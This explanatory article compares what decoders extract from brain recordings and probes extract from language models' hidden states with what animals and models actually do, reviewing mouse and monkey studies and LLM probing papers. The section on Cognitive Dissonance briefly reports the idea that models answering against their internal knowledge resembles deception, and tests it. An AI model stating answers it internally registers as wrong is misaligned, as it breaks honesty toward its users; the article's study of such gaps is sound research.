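# Why decodable information fails to drive behavior in brains and in neural networks

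## What a decoder measures and what behavior measures

A decoder is a statistical model that researchers fit to recorded activity in a brain or an artificial neural network to predict some variable, such as which picture an animal is looking at or whether a sentence that a language model has just read is true. Decoders often outperform the animal or model whose activity they read. The size of that advantage is the decoder-behavior gap, which appears in much the same form in brains and artificial networks.

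In *High precision coding in visual cortex*, Stringer, Michaelos and colleagues (2021) recorded up to 50,000 neurons at once in the visual cortex of mice. They fitted a decoder that could tell apart two patterns whose orientations differed by about a third of a degree. Mice in behavioral tests need a difference almost 100 times as large.

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a small language model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises. The model answered YES every time, although half of the conclusions did not follow. A decoder fitted to the model's internal activity ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one about 96% of the time.

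In both cases the activity seems to contain the information needed for the right answer, but behavior does not reflect it. How surprising that is depends a good deal on how researchers measure the activity and the behavior.

### Fitting a linear decoder

A recording turns each trial into a list of numbers x, one per neuron or, in an artificial network, one per hidden dimension. A linear decoder multiplies each number by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant to get a decision variable, w·x + b. The decoder outputs one answer if this variable is above zero and the other if it is below.

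To find the weights, the researcher needs trials with known labels. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, wanted to predict from a language model's internal activity what a user's request called for: looking something up, calculating, or changing something such as a booking. They used logistic regression, which picks the w and b that minimize

Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))) + λ‖w‖²

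where yᵢ is +1 or −1 according to the label of trial i. A trial adds little to the sum if its decision variable lies far on the correct side of zero, and a lot if it lies far on the wrong side. The last term makes large weights costly, which discourages the decoder from building on accidents of the training trials.

When a recording has more neurons than trials, some set of weights will separate the training trials under almost any labeling, including a random one. A decoder's accuracy should therefore be measured on trials that were not used to fit it. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) describes the usual procedure, cross-validation, which fits the decoder on one part of the data, tests it on the rest, repeats this until each part has served as the test set, and averages the results.

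Choosing the right data to hold out matters as much as holding data out at all. Villuri and colleagues had 30 logical structures, each written out in 20 topics. They fitted the decoder on 29 structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this until each structure had been held out once, so that the decoder could not succeed by recognizing a proof it had already seen in other words. They also used only the training structures to choose which part of the network to read, because choosing the part that scored best on the test trials would inflate the score.

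Neural network researchers call decoders of this kind probes. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) compared them to thermometers because probes take readings at many points in a network without changing it.

### Thresholds in animals

An animal trained to choose between two stimuli makes more errors as the stimuli become more alike. The share of correct choices, plotted against the size of the difference between the stimuli, forms a curve that rises from 50% (chance) toward 100%. The discrimination threshold is the difference at which the curve crosses a set level, usually 75% correct. Testing a decoder on the same pairs of stimuli gives a second curve with a threshold in the same units, so the two thresholds can be compared directly.

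Neural and behavioral thresholds are comparable only if both are set at the same percent correct. *Neuronal Correlations in MT and MST Impair Population Decoding of Opposite Directions* uses 82% because it fits its data with the curve p = 1 − ½·exp(−(c/α)^β), where c is the strength of the stimulus, and takes the threshold at c = α, where p is 1 − 1/(2e), or about 0.82. With β = 1, the same curve reaches 75% at a stimulus strength about 30% lower, so comparing an 82% threshold with a 75% threshold could create a modest gap by itself. *Visual Motion and Form Integration in the Behaving Ferret* recalculated its behavioral thresholds at 75% for this reason. The ferrets judged the direction of moving dots, and thresholds were measured as the share of dots moving together. The average behavioral threshold was 32% and the median neural threshold was 35%, so a gap is not inevitable, though the neural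 and behavioral data came from different ferrets.

### From hidden state to answer in a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the network keeps a vector of numbers called the hidden state, and each layer updates that vector using the hidden states of earlier tokens. Choo and colleagues read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, where it can include information from the whole question and the model has not yet begun its answer.

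After the last layer, a fixed matrix called the unembedding turns the hidden state into a raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities, and the model emits either the most probable token or one sampled from the distribution. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that this direct link between hidden state and output exists only at the final layer. Information that a probe finds in a middle layer must still pass through the remaining layers before it can affect the output.

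For a yes-or-no question, the relevant quantity is the logit margin, which is the logit for YES minus the logit for NO. Villuri and colleagues write it as m = u·h, where h is the final hidden state and u is the difference between the unembedding matrix's rows for the two words. If the model may answer only YES or NO and takes the higher score, it answers YES whenever m is above zero. The model's last step is therefore also a linear decoder. Its weights u come from training the entire network on everything it does, whereas a researcher fits w for one question. Free-form answers are harder to score because the model may use neither word, and the researcher must then decide how to count the answer.

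The simplest measure of a model's performance is accuracy, the share of right answers. Many probe studies report the AUC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Neuroscientists use the same idea for single cells. The analysis in *Shape Invariant Coding of Motion Direction in Somatosensory Cortex* repeatedly drew one response to a neuron's preferred direction of motion and one to another direction, and counted how often the first was larger.

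Unlike AUC, accuracy depends on the decision cutoff. Suppose two valid conclusions give logit margins of 5 and 4, and two invalid ones give 3 and 2. Every valid case ranks above every invalid case, so the AUC of the margin is 1. But all four margins are above the cutoff of zero, so the model answers YES every time and its accuracy is 50%. A gap between a probe's AUC and a model's accuracy can therefore partly reflect the difference in metrics. In the study by Villuri and colleagues, the probe's AUC was 0.964 but its accuracy was 0.898, which is the figure to compare with the model's accuracy of 0.500.

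### The data-processing inequality

Mutual information, written I(S; R), measures how much knowing a response R reduces uncertainty about a stimulus S. If behavior B depends on the stimulus only by way of R, then

I(S; B) ≤ I(S; R)

By the data-processing inequality, no processing of the activity can add information about the stimulus that the activity lacked. Eyherabide and Samengo (2018) give the matching result for accuracy in *Assessing the Relevance of Specific Response Features in the Neural Code*, where the best possible decoder of a later stage cannot be more accurate than the best possible decoder of an earlier one. Villuri and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the chain from final hidden state to logit margin to emitted word.

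The condition about R can fail, because signals may reach behavior by routes that bypass the recorded neurons. In a language model, the later layers draw on the hidden states of many tokens, but a probe typically reads just one.

Where the chain holds, the inequality allows any amount of information to be lost at each step, and some loss is normal. *Emergence of transformation-tolerant representations of visual objects in rat lateral extrastriate cortex* reports that neurons in the rat primary visual cortex carried about 0.12 bits of information about the stimulus, and neurons in a later visual area carried about half that. The lost information was about brightness, while information about higher-level features changed little. An animal that has to recognize objects can tolerate that loss. A gap between an early stage and behavior therefore needs explaining only when it is large and the missing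 information is relevant to the task.

Unlike mutual information, a linear decoder's score can rise with processing. Alain and Bengio put linear probes throughout ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, and the probes' error fell from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% near the output, although no layer can hold more information about the picture than the pixels do. Error can fall across layers even before the network is trained. In a small network for recognizing handwritten digits, the layers cut the probes' error from 8% to 2% while the weights were still random.

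Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, explain how processing can make a label easier to decode without violating the data processing inequality. The inequality concerns an ideal observer who already knows the true probabilities. An observer who must learn from a limited number of examples can benefit from processing, but can also be harmed by it. With very little data, the large vectors produced by the language model BERT left their simulated learner worse off than having no representation. *Conditional probing* (2021) describes a good representation as one that makes the label more accessible without adding information. So when a probe does better at layer 20 than at layer 5, the layers in between have put existing information into a form that a weighted sum can extract. The probe's improvement doesn't show whether the rest of the network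 also extracts it.

### Where the comparison is unfair

The decoder usually has the easier job, partly because it is trained on labels. Choo and colleagues trained their probes on 1,600 labelled requests, 200 for each of eight classes, and compared them with models given four worked examples in a prompt. Some of the labels follow conventions that are hard to guess. For example, "find a hotel" counts as a request that changes nothing in the world, even if the user intends to book one afterward. A probe can learn such conventions from hundreds of cases, while a model has to infer them from four examples and any explanation in the prompt, so part of any gap between the two may be due to the model's unfamiliarity with the labelling scheme.

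A decoder can sometimes outperform behavior even with few labels. In *Revealing economic facts* (2025), a linear model with only a few dozen labelled samples often estimated economic and other statistics better than the language model's own text did. Labels help a decoder find information, but it can succeed on properly held-out trials only if the activity carries something associated with the label, which may not be what the researcher had in mind.

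A decoder is also trained to predict one fixed variable, which the researcher chooses. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to tell black pieces from white ones scored between 62% and 75%. Probes trained instead to tell the pieces of the player about to move from the opponent's scored 99%. An animal or a language model can't choose the variable in this way. It must do the task as the experimenter sets it, using machinery that serves many other tasks.

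A decoder also learns under different conditions than the brain or network it reads. A researcher fits the decoder using the correct answer to every trial, and can reuse the same data as often as needed. A laboratory animal learns from reward, one choice at a time, while also attending to hunger, fatigue and its surroundings. A language model learns mostly by predicting text, and then from feedback on its answers. Villuri and colleagues point out that human feedback favors responses that sound fluent and confident, and that it never directly supervises the hidden states.

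In brains, the size of the gap also depends on the recording. Sriram, Li and colleagues (2019), in *A Sparse Probabilistic Code Underlies the Limits of Behavioral Discrimination*, found that single neurons in mouse visual cortex did not reliably indicate the orientation of barely perceptible stimuli, but that performance improved quickly when they combined neurons. Marius Pachitariu, who worked on the mouse study by Stringer and colleagues, explains in Janelia's *Noisy solo neurons show consistency in groups* that more neurons and more stimuli let an experimenter measure finer differences. A decoder's threshold therefore depends on the recording method and the number of trials as well as on the brain. The decoder may also use a signal that the brain itself does not process. Brain scanners measure blood oxygen in blocks of tissue more than two millimeters across, which is coarser than the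 columns of cells that code for orientation, and Ritchie and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about what a decoder picks up from such scans.

A decoder can also miss information that the animal can use. Most recordings capture only a fraction of the neurons available to the animal, and a linear decoder will miss information that only a more complicated function could extract. A low decoding score is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent, as the first attempt to decode information from the Othello network shows.

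### Four candidate explanations

A large gap between decoding and behavior that remains after a fair comparison could have several explanations. The system may read out its own activity inefficiently because it weights its neurons or hidden dimensions badly or sets its decision cutoff in the wrong place. Noise shared by many neurons may limit what any readout can extract, so that a decoder that ignores this noise, or an extrapolation from a small recording, overestimates how much information the whole population carries. The activity may carry the information, but no later stage may use it for the choice at hand. Or the decoder's success may come from the decoder itself, its labels, or cues in the data, in which case the system never had the knowledge that the decoder appeared to find.

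## Where neural decoders outperform animals

In brains, the gap ranges from none to a factor of about 100. *On the Number of Neurons and Time Scale of Integration* uses the name "sensory noise" hypothesis for a long-standing idea that predicts no gap. Sensory neurons respond differently each time the same stimulus appears, and the hypothesis holds that this variation is the main limit on how accurately an animal can judge what it sees or hears. An ideal decoder of the relevant neurons should then be about as sensitive as the animal.

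### Single neurons in monkeys

The classic test used the middle temporal area (MT), a region of the monkey's visual cortex where most neurons respond to motion in a particular direction. *Neuronal correlates of a perceptual decision* (Newsome, Britten and Movshon, 1989) reported that most MT neurons were at least as sensitive and reliable as the monkey. *The Analysis of Visual Motion* (Britten, Shadlen and colleagues, 1992) gave the full account, based on 216 neurons from three macaques.

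A monkey watched a patch of flickering dots for two seconds. Some of the dots moved together in one of two opposite directions, while the rest appeared at random. The monkey then looked toward one of two lights to report the direction. The researchers recorded one neuron at a time and adjusted the position, size, speed and direction of the dots to suit that neuron. They measured the neuron and the monkey's behavior on the same trials. Most earlier comparisons had measured neurons and behavior at different times, often in different species, and had usually found neurons to be much less sensitive than the observer.

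For each strength of motion, the researchers computed the AUC of the neuron's spike counts for its preferred direction against those for the opposite direction. The AUC equals the accuracy of an observer who compares the neuron with an otherwise identical imaginary neuron that prefers the opposite direction, and chooses the direction preferred by whichever fires more.

In one typical session, the neuron needed 4.4% of the dots to move together to reach 82% correct, and the monkey needed 6.1%. Across all 216 neurons, the neuron's threshold averaged 1.19 times the monkey's, and for about half of them the neuron's and monkey's curves were statistically indistinguishable. The ratio varied widely between neurons. One neuron had a threshold of 4.7% when the monkey's was 13.0%, and another had a threshold of 27.0% when the monkey's was 3.1%.

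If one neuron does about as well as the monkey, many neurons together should do much better. Averaging N independent neurons shrinks their noise by a factor of √N, so 16 neurons should cut the threshold to a quarter. Britten and colleagues got this result when they simulated pools of their recorded neurons. Shared noise reduces the benefit. With a correlation of 0.25 between neurons, the simulated threshold stopped falling at 36% of the monkey's, however large the pool was. Even so, the pool was nearly three times as sensitive as the animal.

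The two-second stimulus may explain part of it. A spike count becomes more reliable the longer one counts, so if the monkey decides early, the later spikes improve the neuron's score without helping the monkey. Britten and colleagues concluded that the animals used the full two seconds, because two monkeys and two people did better with longer viewing times in a control experiment. But an average improvement doesn't show that a monkey keeps gathering evidence to the end of every trial. In *Estimates of the contribution of single neurons to perception depend on timescale*, Cohen and Newsome (2009) let monkeys answer when they were ready and matched the neural measurement to the decision time. They concluded that the original experiments had overestimated the neurons' sensitivity relative to the monkey's. Together with new measurements of noise correlations, the shorter counting time accounted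 much better for the monkeys' performance.

The average neuron compares less well with the animal in other tasks. In *A neural correlate of perceptual segmentation in macaque middle temporal cortical area*, monkeys reported whether a moving pattern looked like one coherent surface or two transparent ones. MT neurons were on average significantly less sensitive than the monkeys, though the best neurons matched or exceeded the animals.

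### Tens of thousands of neurons in mice

Stringer and colleagues studied real pools of neurons in mice instead of simulated ones. The mice ran freely on a floating ball while striped patterns appeared on a screen, and a microscope recorded calcium signals, which rise when neurons fire. Single neurons were very noisy, and the stimulus accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in a typical neuron's response.

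In recordings of about 20,000 neurons responding to stripes at every angle around the circle, the team first tried a decoder that treated each neuron's noise as independent. Its median error was 2.3°. When they split the neurons into two groups and decoded each separately, the two groups' errors had a correlation of 0.65, so the noise was not independent. A linear decoder, which can give less weight to neurons whose errors coincide, cut the median error to 1.0°.

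The researchers then showed about 4,000 stimuli between 43° and 47°, or 1,000 per degree instead of 10, and had the decoder classify each one only as above or below 45°. This produced the threshold of about 0.35° at 75% correct. When they blocked the laser as a control, the decoder failed completely, which rules out light leaking from the screen into the microscope as the source of the result. In higher visual areas, which receive signals from the primary visual cortex, the threshold was 0.37°, so the fine detail travels at least one step further.

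Stringer and colleagues took the behavioral threshold for mice, 20° to 30°, from earlier studies, some of which measured it directly while others only allowed an estimate. Highly trained people reach about 1° in this kind of task, so the decoder applied to mouse visual cortex also outperformed human observers.

#### Ruling out simple causes

The team tested several ordinary explanations for the mismatch using the broader set of stimuli, for which the decoder's baseline threshold was about 1.06°. The threshold was 1.27° on trials when the mouse was not running, so running made only a modest difference. That fits *Locomotion selectively enhances visual speed encoding in mouse medial higher visual areas*, where running improved the decoding of visual speed from the primary visual cortex and some higher areas. Fitting the decoder on the first half of a session and testing it on the second half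 gave a threshold of 1.17°, so the code did not drift much within a session.

The researchers also made the pictures smaller, cut their duration from 750 to 100 milliseconds, set the stripes in motion, lowered the contrast and added noise. The decoder's worst result was 1.86°, for moving stripes at low contrast. Duration matters because the decoder used about a second of activity after each stimulus appeared, and Sriram and colleagues found that mice reach their best performance in an orientation task in under 100 milliseconds. Extra viewing time, which affected the monkey experiments, can explain little of a gap this large between the decoder and the mice.

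#### More neurons and more trials

Shared noise that exactly mimics a change in the stimulus would put a floor under the decoder's error. To look for one, Stringer and colleagues refitted the decoder on random subsets of neurons and trials. They described the error with curves of the form

error(N) = α + β/√N

where N is the number of neurons. The second term is noise that averages away as neurons are added, and α is the floor. A similar term describes the benefit of more training trials.

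With the narrow range of stimuli, the error was still falling at the largest numbers of neurons and trials. The fitted curve gave a minimum error of about 0.1° for unlimited neurons and trials, but this extrapolates far beyond the data, and an error that small is hard to distinguish from zero. Still, the trend shows that 0.35° is better read as a limit of the experiment than of the mouse's visual cortex. Janelia acknowledges that several other recent studies found a closer match between what visual neurons can distinguish and how mice behave. Those studies recorded fewer neurons, which helps explain the smaller gap.

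#### Simulated learners

Stringer and colleagues also asked whether the gap arises because a mouse, unlike the decoder, has to learn one trial at a time. They simulated simple learners that formed a weighted sum of the recorded activity, gave an answer, and then adjusted the weight of each neuron k by

Δwₖ = η · E · xₖ

where xₖ is the neuron's response, η sets the speed of learning, and E is a teaching signal. In the simplest learner, E was the correct label. In another, it was the difference between the label and the learner's prediction. A third replaced that difference with feedback about whether the answer was right or wrong, which is closer to what an animal gets from a reward.

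On an easy task, with angles between 5° and 30° on either side of the boundary, all three learners learned to perform perfectly within a few trials. On a hard task, with angles no more than 2° from the boundary, the simplest learner reached only 66% correct, the one that used right-or-wrong feedback reached 81%, and the one that used its prediction error reached 83%. The best linear decoder, with access to all the past trials, reached 85%. Learning trial by trial with a good learning rule is therefore nearly as accurate as using the best linear decoder.

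Mice might use a worse rule. The researchers tried some crude ones, such as relying on the single best neuron, learning from just one example of each category, or trying 100 random sets of weights and keeping the best. These scored between 65% and 90% on the easy task, roughly as well as mice do on similar tasks. But many things could produce scores in that range, including lapses of attention, so the resemblance doesn't show that mice learn in any of these ways. The success of the better learners is more useful, because it shows that a fairly simple biological mechanism could learn to use the information.

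#### Errors during a task

If noise in the visual cortex caused a mouse's mistakes, activity there should resemble the wrong stimulus on error trials. The published version of the study added a test of this prediction. According to *High precision coding* (Burrows, 2021), a write-up of a seminar by Stringer, the team re-analyzed earlier recordings from many cortical regions in mice performing a visual discrimination task. They trained decoders on both correct and incorrect trials to identify the stimulus. As the mouse began to respond, the decoders' output followed its choice more closely than the stimulus in every region except the primary sensory areas.

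Stringer and colleagues concluded that variation in the primary visual cortex could not explain why behavior varied, and that activity related to the response arose across a network of non-sensory areas. *Heterogeneous Medial Prefrontal Cortex Ensembles Exhibit Reproducible Internal Temporal Dynamics* describes a similar division in more recent mouse recordings. The left or right choice was decodable from the medial prefrontal cortex before the mouse acted, but never from the primary somatosensory cortex, which processes touch.

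This is better evidence about the source of mistakes than the hundredfold figure, because the neural activity and the choices come from the same trials. It does not show that mice could learn to report a difference of a third of a degree. The fine information might serve another purpose, such as guiding movement or detecting change, but be unavailable for the choice the experimenter rewards.

### Small gaps in vision and hearing

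People and monkeys find it harder to judge an object when other objects surround it, an effect called crowding. *Spatial contextual effects in primary visual cortex limit feature representation under crowding* (Henry and Kohn, 2020) measured crowding in behavior and in the primary visual cortex. Three monkeys judged whether a striped patch was tilted more than 45° or less. Their average threshold was 2.8° when the patch appeared alone and 5.0° when similar patches surrounded it.

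The researchers then recorded from small populations of neurons in six other monkeys, under anesthesia. The most informative populations had thresholds similar to the behavioral ones, and the surrounding patches raised these thresholds by nearly 50%, compared with an average of 59% in behavior. But across all 18 populations the rise was only 8%, because the patches hardly affected the less informative populations. One example population had a threshold of 8.2° for the patch alone, much worse than a monkey's.

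The thresholds are similar partly because of the number of neurons recorded, since the mouse recordings suggest that many more neurons would have lowered the decoder's thresholds a good deal. The effect of the surrounding patches is more informative because it is measured within each population. It faded as the patches moved away from the target, and disappeared at about the distance at which crowding disappears in human vision. Since the decoder was fitted separately to each kind of display, the patches made the information harder to extract even for the best linear readout. So some of what an animal fails to see is missing from its visual cortex, at least in a form that a weighted sum can use.

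In *Stable sound decoding despite modulated sound representation in the auditory cortex*, Funamizu, Marbach and Zador (2023) recorded from six mice during a hearing task. Each sound was a 0.6-second burst of short overlapping tones, and the mouse licked a spout on the left or right to report whether most of the tones were low or high. The researchers imaged about 280 neurons in a typical session.

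The best single neuron was more accurate than the mouse in 25% of one type of session and 55% of another. The comparison favors the neuron, since the researchers picked the best one out of a few hundred. In the second type of session, correct answers on one side earned three times as much reward as correct answers on the other. A mouse that was unsure of the sound could get more reward by choosing the higher-reward side more often, even though this made it less accurate. The decoder was scored only on identifying the sound, so some of the neuron's advantage in these sessions may reflect a sensible choice by the mouse.

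A decoder using many neurons together was often more accurate than the mouse, but it typically needed only eight neurons to reach 95% of its best score. When the researchers scrambled the trials to remove noise correlations, the score kept rising as they added neurons. Shared noise evidently limits how much this population can contribute, whereas decoding in the mouse visual cortex improved steadily with more neurons. But this noise cannot be the only limit on behavior, because the decoder still outperforms the mouse. Funamizu and colleagues also caution that they cannot be sure the mouse uses this activity at all. Testing that would require silencing or damaging the auditory cortex.

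### Images that monkeys cannot identify

A gap can also appear when behavior is at chance. In *Perceptually unidentifiable stimuli influence cortical processing and behavioral performance*, Pojoga, Kharas and Dragoi (2020) hid a natural image for 33 milliseconds in a rapid 1.6-second sequence of striped patterns. Two monkeys did no better than guessing when they had to report which of two images they had seen. People shown images this briefly could not tell whether they had seen a mammal or a bird.

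The researchers then recorded about 22 visually responsive neurons at a time in the primary visual cortex. A linear decoder identified which of four orientations an image had, and it was correct more often than the 25% expected by chance, even when the image appeared for only 17 milliseconds.

The decoder and the monkeys had different tasks, though. The decoder distinguished rotated versions of one image, while the monkeys had to distinguish two different images. The monkeys also had to find the image, which appeared at an unpredictable moment, among 1.6 seconds of distracting patterns. The decoder received the right 34 milliseconds of each trial, because the researchers lined up the neural activity with that moment before decoding. The monkeys sometimes detected that an image was there, so the images were not entirely invisible.

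A later test showed that the brief images had a lasting effect. After 200 presentations, the monkeys saw clearly visible pairs of images and judged whether both had the same orientation. They were right 75% of the time for the image from the hidden presentations and 70% for a new one. Their orientation threshold was 6.0° for the familiar image and 8.7° for the new one. A single behavioral test may therefore miss information that doesn't affect a monkey's choice at the time but can affect its performance later.

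### Does the comparison hold up?

Most of the animals with the best decoding results were not performing the task. The mice in the large recordings did not have to report anything, the monkeys in the crowding recordings were unconscious, and the monkeys shown the hidden images only had to keep their eyes still. If attention or effort changes the neural code, a decoder fitted to these recordings may describe a state that never occurs when the animal makes a choice.

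In the monkey motion experiments, Britten and colleagues measured 86 neurons both while a monkey judged the motion and while it merely looked at a fixed point for a reward. Somewhat reassuringly, the neurons' thresholds did not differ between the two conditions. But that result covers only single neurons in one area, and a population could still change in ways that single neurons do not reveal. Researchers can now record large populations during a task. Ebrahimi, Lecoq and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent reliability in sensory cortical coding and inter-area communication*, followed more than 21,000 neurons in eight cortical areas over five days while mice performed a visual discrimination task.

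Giving the decoder the same task as the animal also makes the comparison fairer. In *Neural Sensitivity to Radial Frequency Patterns in the Visual Cortex*, young macaques had to choose among four shapes, and the decoder made the same four-way choice.

The behavioral threshold is at least as uncertain as the neural one. It depends on how long an animal has trained and how much it wants the reward. The monkeys in the motion experiments learned the basic task in about two weeks, needed another four to reach a stable threshold, and then trained for three to five more months on other speeds, positions and directions. Their thresholds rose every time the conditions changed. By the end they did about as well as people. Lost interest could not explain their mistakes on weak motion, because they were almost always right when the motion was strong.

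Estimates of orientation thresholds in mice vary considerably. *Broadband visual stimuli improve neuronal representation and sensory perception* reports thresholds of 47° to 50°, well above the 20° to 30° that Stringer and colleagues used. Its criterion was slightly easier, at 72.7% correct instead of 75%, which would lower the thresholds and so cannot explain the difference. The same experiments found that stimuli whose stripes covered a wider range of orientations were easier to distinguish, both for the mice and from activity in their primary visual cortex. Better information in the visual cortex can therefore improve behavior, even if the animal does not use most of it.

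The size of the gap in mice depends heavily on which thresholds one compares. Dividing a behavioral threshold of 50° by the best decoding threshold of 0.35° gives a factor of about 140. Dividing a behavioral threshold of 20° by 1.86°, the decoder's worst result with the broader set of stimuli, gives about 11. The second comparison deliberately disfavors the decoder by setting the mouse's performance under better viewing conditions against decoding from faint, moving stripes. Even that factor is several times the advantage that the simulated pools of MT neurons had over well-trained monkeys.

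## Where probes outperform language models' answers

Researchers who study animals often have to compare one animal's neurons with another's behavior. A language model produces hidden states and an answer in the same run, so researchers can compare a probe with the model's answer on the same input. But a model can express an answer in several ways, and the gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's can be large, small or negative depending on which way researchers measure.

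### Probes and direct questions succeed on different inputs

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, compared two ways of getting a verdict from GPT2-XL and GPT-J, which are both tiny by current standards. One was to ask a question and see which of two answers got the higher probability. The other was to give the model a question together with a proposed answer, and use a linear probe on the final hidden state to predict whether that answer was correct. The material came from BoolQ (general yes-or-no questions), SciQ (science exam questions) and CREAK (true and false factual claims). GPT-J's accuracy, in percent, was:

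| | BoolQ | SciQ | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 61.8 | 84.1 | 50.4 |
| Probe | 62.5 | 88.6 | 71.0 |
| Both combined | 62.7 | 90.5 | 71.3 |

The 20-point gap on CREAK is the least convincing, because GPT-J's direct answers there were no better than guessing. Liu and colleagues tried only one main prompt wording per experiment and thought that better wordings probably existed, especially for CREAK.

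The combined method takes a weighted average of the two probabilities:

p = λ·p(probe) + (1 − λ)·p(question)

The researchers chose λ using 500 separate examples. The average beat the probe in four of the six combinations of model and dataset, so the direct answers must have contained some information that the probe missed. On BoolQ and SciQ, the direct answer was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse.

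Liu and colleagues looked for cases in which the probe was confidently right and the direct answer confidently wrong, which would fit some earlier researchers' comparison of the gap to deception. They found a significant number only on CREAK. In most disagreements, the probe or the direct answer had low confidence, and the probe's advantage was that its confidence matched its accuracy better.

The probe also had the advantage of training on labelled examples. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question-answer pairs, its direct answers became 6.9% more accurate than the probe on SciQ and 4.0% more accurate on CREAK, though the probe was still 1.7% more accurate on BoolQ.

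### Reading the answer tokens

Models usually answer in sentences, so researchers must choose which token to probe. Earlier studies mostly used the last token of the prompt or of the response. In a response such as "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the answer, "Hartford", is in neither position. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, instead probed the exact answer tokens, which are the tokens that would change whether the answer is correct if they were altered. They used another language model to find these tokens in each response.

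Researchers tested two versions each of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on ten datasets, and trained probes to predict whether each model's answers were correct. For the instruction-tuned Mistral on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the probe's AUC was 0.76 at the end of the question, 0.71 at the last token of the response and 0.85 at the answer itself.

Focusing on the answer tokens also improved scores based on the model's output. The lowest token logit in the whole response predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.63, while the lowest among just the answer tokens reached 0.75. The probe beat this better baseline by 0.10 for Mistral but only 0.04 for Llama. Its lead was much larger on WinoBias, which tests whether a model can tell whom a pronoun refers to. Mistral's probe reached 0.92 there, and none of the output scores in the main comparison exceeded 0.59.

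A probe could do well on such a test by detecting which questions are hard, even if it had no information about which answer is right. Orgad and colleagues therefore sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to select one. They compared this method with greedy decoding (where the model emits its most probable token at every step), selecting one of the 30 answers at random, and selecting the most common answer.

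The most striking results are for questions where at least half of the samples gave the same wrong answer but the right one appeared at least once. Asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, Mistral answered Caerleon 29 times and Blaenavon, the right answer, once. The probe picked Blaenavon. Across all such questions, the instruction-tuned Mistral's accuracy was:

| | TriviaQA | Math | WinoBias |
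|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer | 11% | 10% | 18% |
| Random sample | 15% | 20% | 20% |
| Most common answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Probe's choice | 53% | 82% | 54% |

The zeros occur because the researchers selected only questions for which a wrong answer dominated the samples. The model did better than the probe on TriviaQA questions that Mistral mostly answered correctly, where its most common answer was right 99% of the time and the probe's choice was right 89% of the time.

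The probe can correct many of a model's repeated errors, but it also overrules some correct answers, so the fairest single measure is accuracy across all questions. On TriviaQA as a whole, greedy decoding was right 63% of the time, the most common answer 67%, and the probe's choice 71%. The probe did not help in every case. The version of Mistral without instruction tuning scored 62% with the probe, slightly less than with greedy decoding or the most common answer. On math problems, the instruction-tuned Llama scored 91% with either the probe or the most common answer.

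### Knowledge as a ranking of answers

Choosing one answer from 30 tests only whether the probe gets the top of the list right. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, proposed a measure that uses the whole list. Take a question, a set of correct answers (often different wordings of the same name) and a set of plausible wrong ones. Pair every correct answer with every wrong one. If S(a) is the score that some method gives to answer a, then

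K = (number of pairs with S(correct) > S(wrong)) / (total number of pairs)

K resembles the AUC, but it compares only answers to the same question, so a method does not raise its K by separating easy questions from hard ones. Gekhman and colleagues also count how often K equals 1, which they treat as perfect knowledge of a fact.

The measure depends on the scoring method. External methods can use only the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens, while internal methods can also use its hidden states. By this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if some internal method gives a higher average K than every external method, by a statistically significant margin.

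The researchers tested three external methods. The first is the probability of generating the answer, which multiplies the probabilities of its tokens:

P(a|q) = P(a₁|q) · P(a₂|q, a₁) · … · P(aₙ|q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

The second method takes the nth root of this product, where n is the number of tokens, because the product tends to shrink as answers get longer. For the third method, called P(True), the researchers show the model the question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and record the probability the model gives to the option for "correct".

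#### The experiment

Gekhman and colleagues asked instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B roughly 1,700 questions each. The models had to name a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. These questions have a single right answer that is hard to guess.

For each question, they collected the greedy answer and 1,000 random samples. For 64% of questions, the dataset's own answer was not among these, so they added it by hand. A larger model from a different family then judged which answers were correct. Simple text matching recognized only 19% to 40% of the correct answers, depending on the type of question.

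The internal method was a linear probe on the model's hidden state after it had read the question and a proposed answer. The researchers trained the probe on 2,000 other questions, all of which the model had answered correctly with greedy decoding. For each question, they used that correct answer and one wrong answer sampled from the same model. If the correct answers had come from questions the model could answer and the wrong ones from questions it could not, the probe might have learned to recognize familiar questions instead of correct answers.

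The probe had a higher average K than all three external methods for every model and every type of question. Its average advantage over the best external method was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. These percentages are relative, so a rise in K from 0.5 to 0.7 would count as 40%.

No experiment can compare a probe with every external method. A better prompt, or a classifier trained on the output probabilities, might close some of the gap, while a better internal method than the probe might widen it.

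#### The Volvo B58

One of the questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma's candidates included two correct answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs. The four methods scored them as follows:

| Answer | Correct? | P(a\|q) | Length-adjusted | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
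| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈0 | 0.041 | ≈0 | 0.002 |
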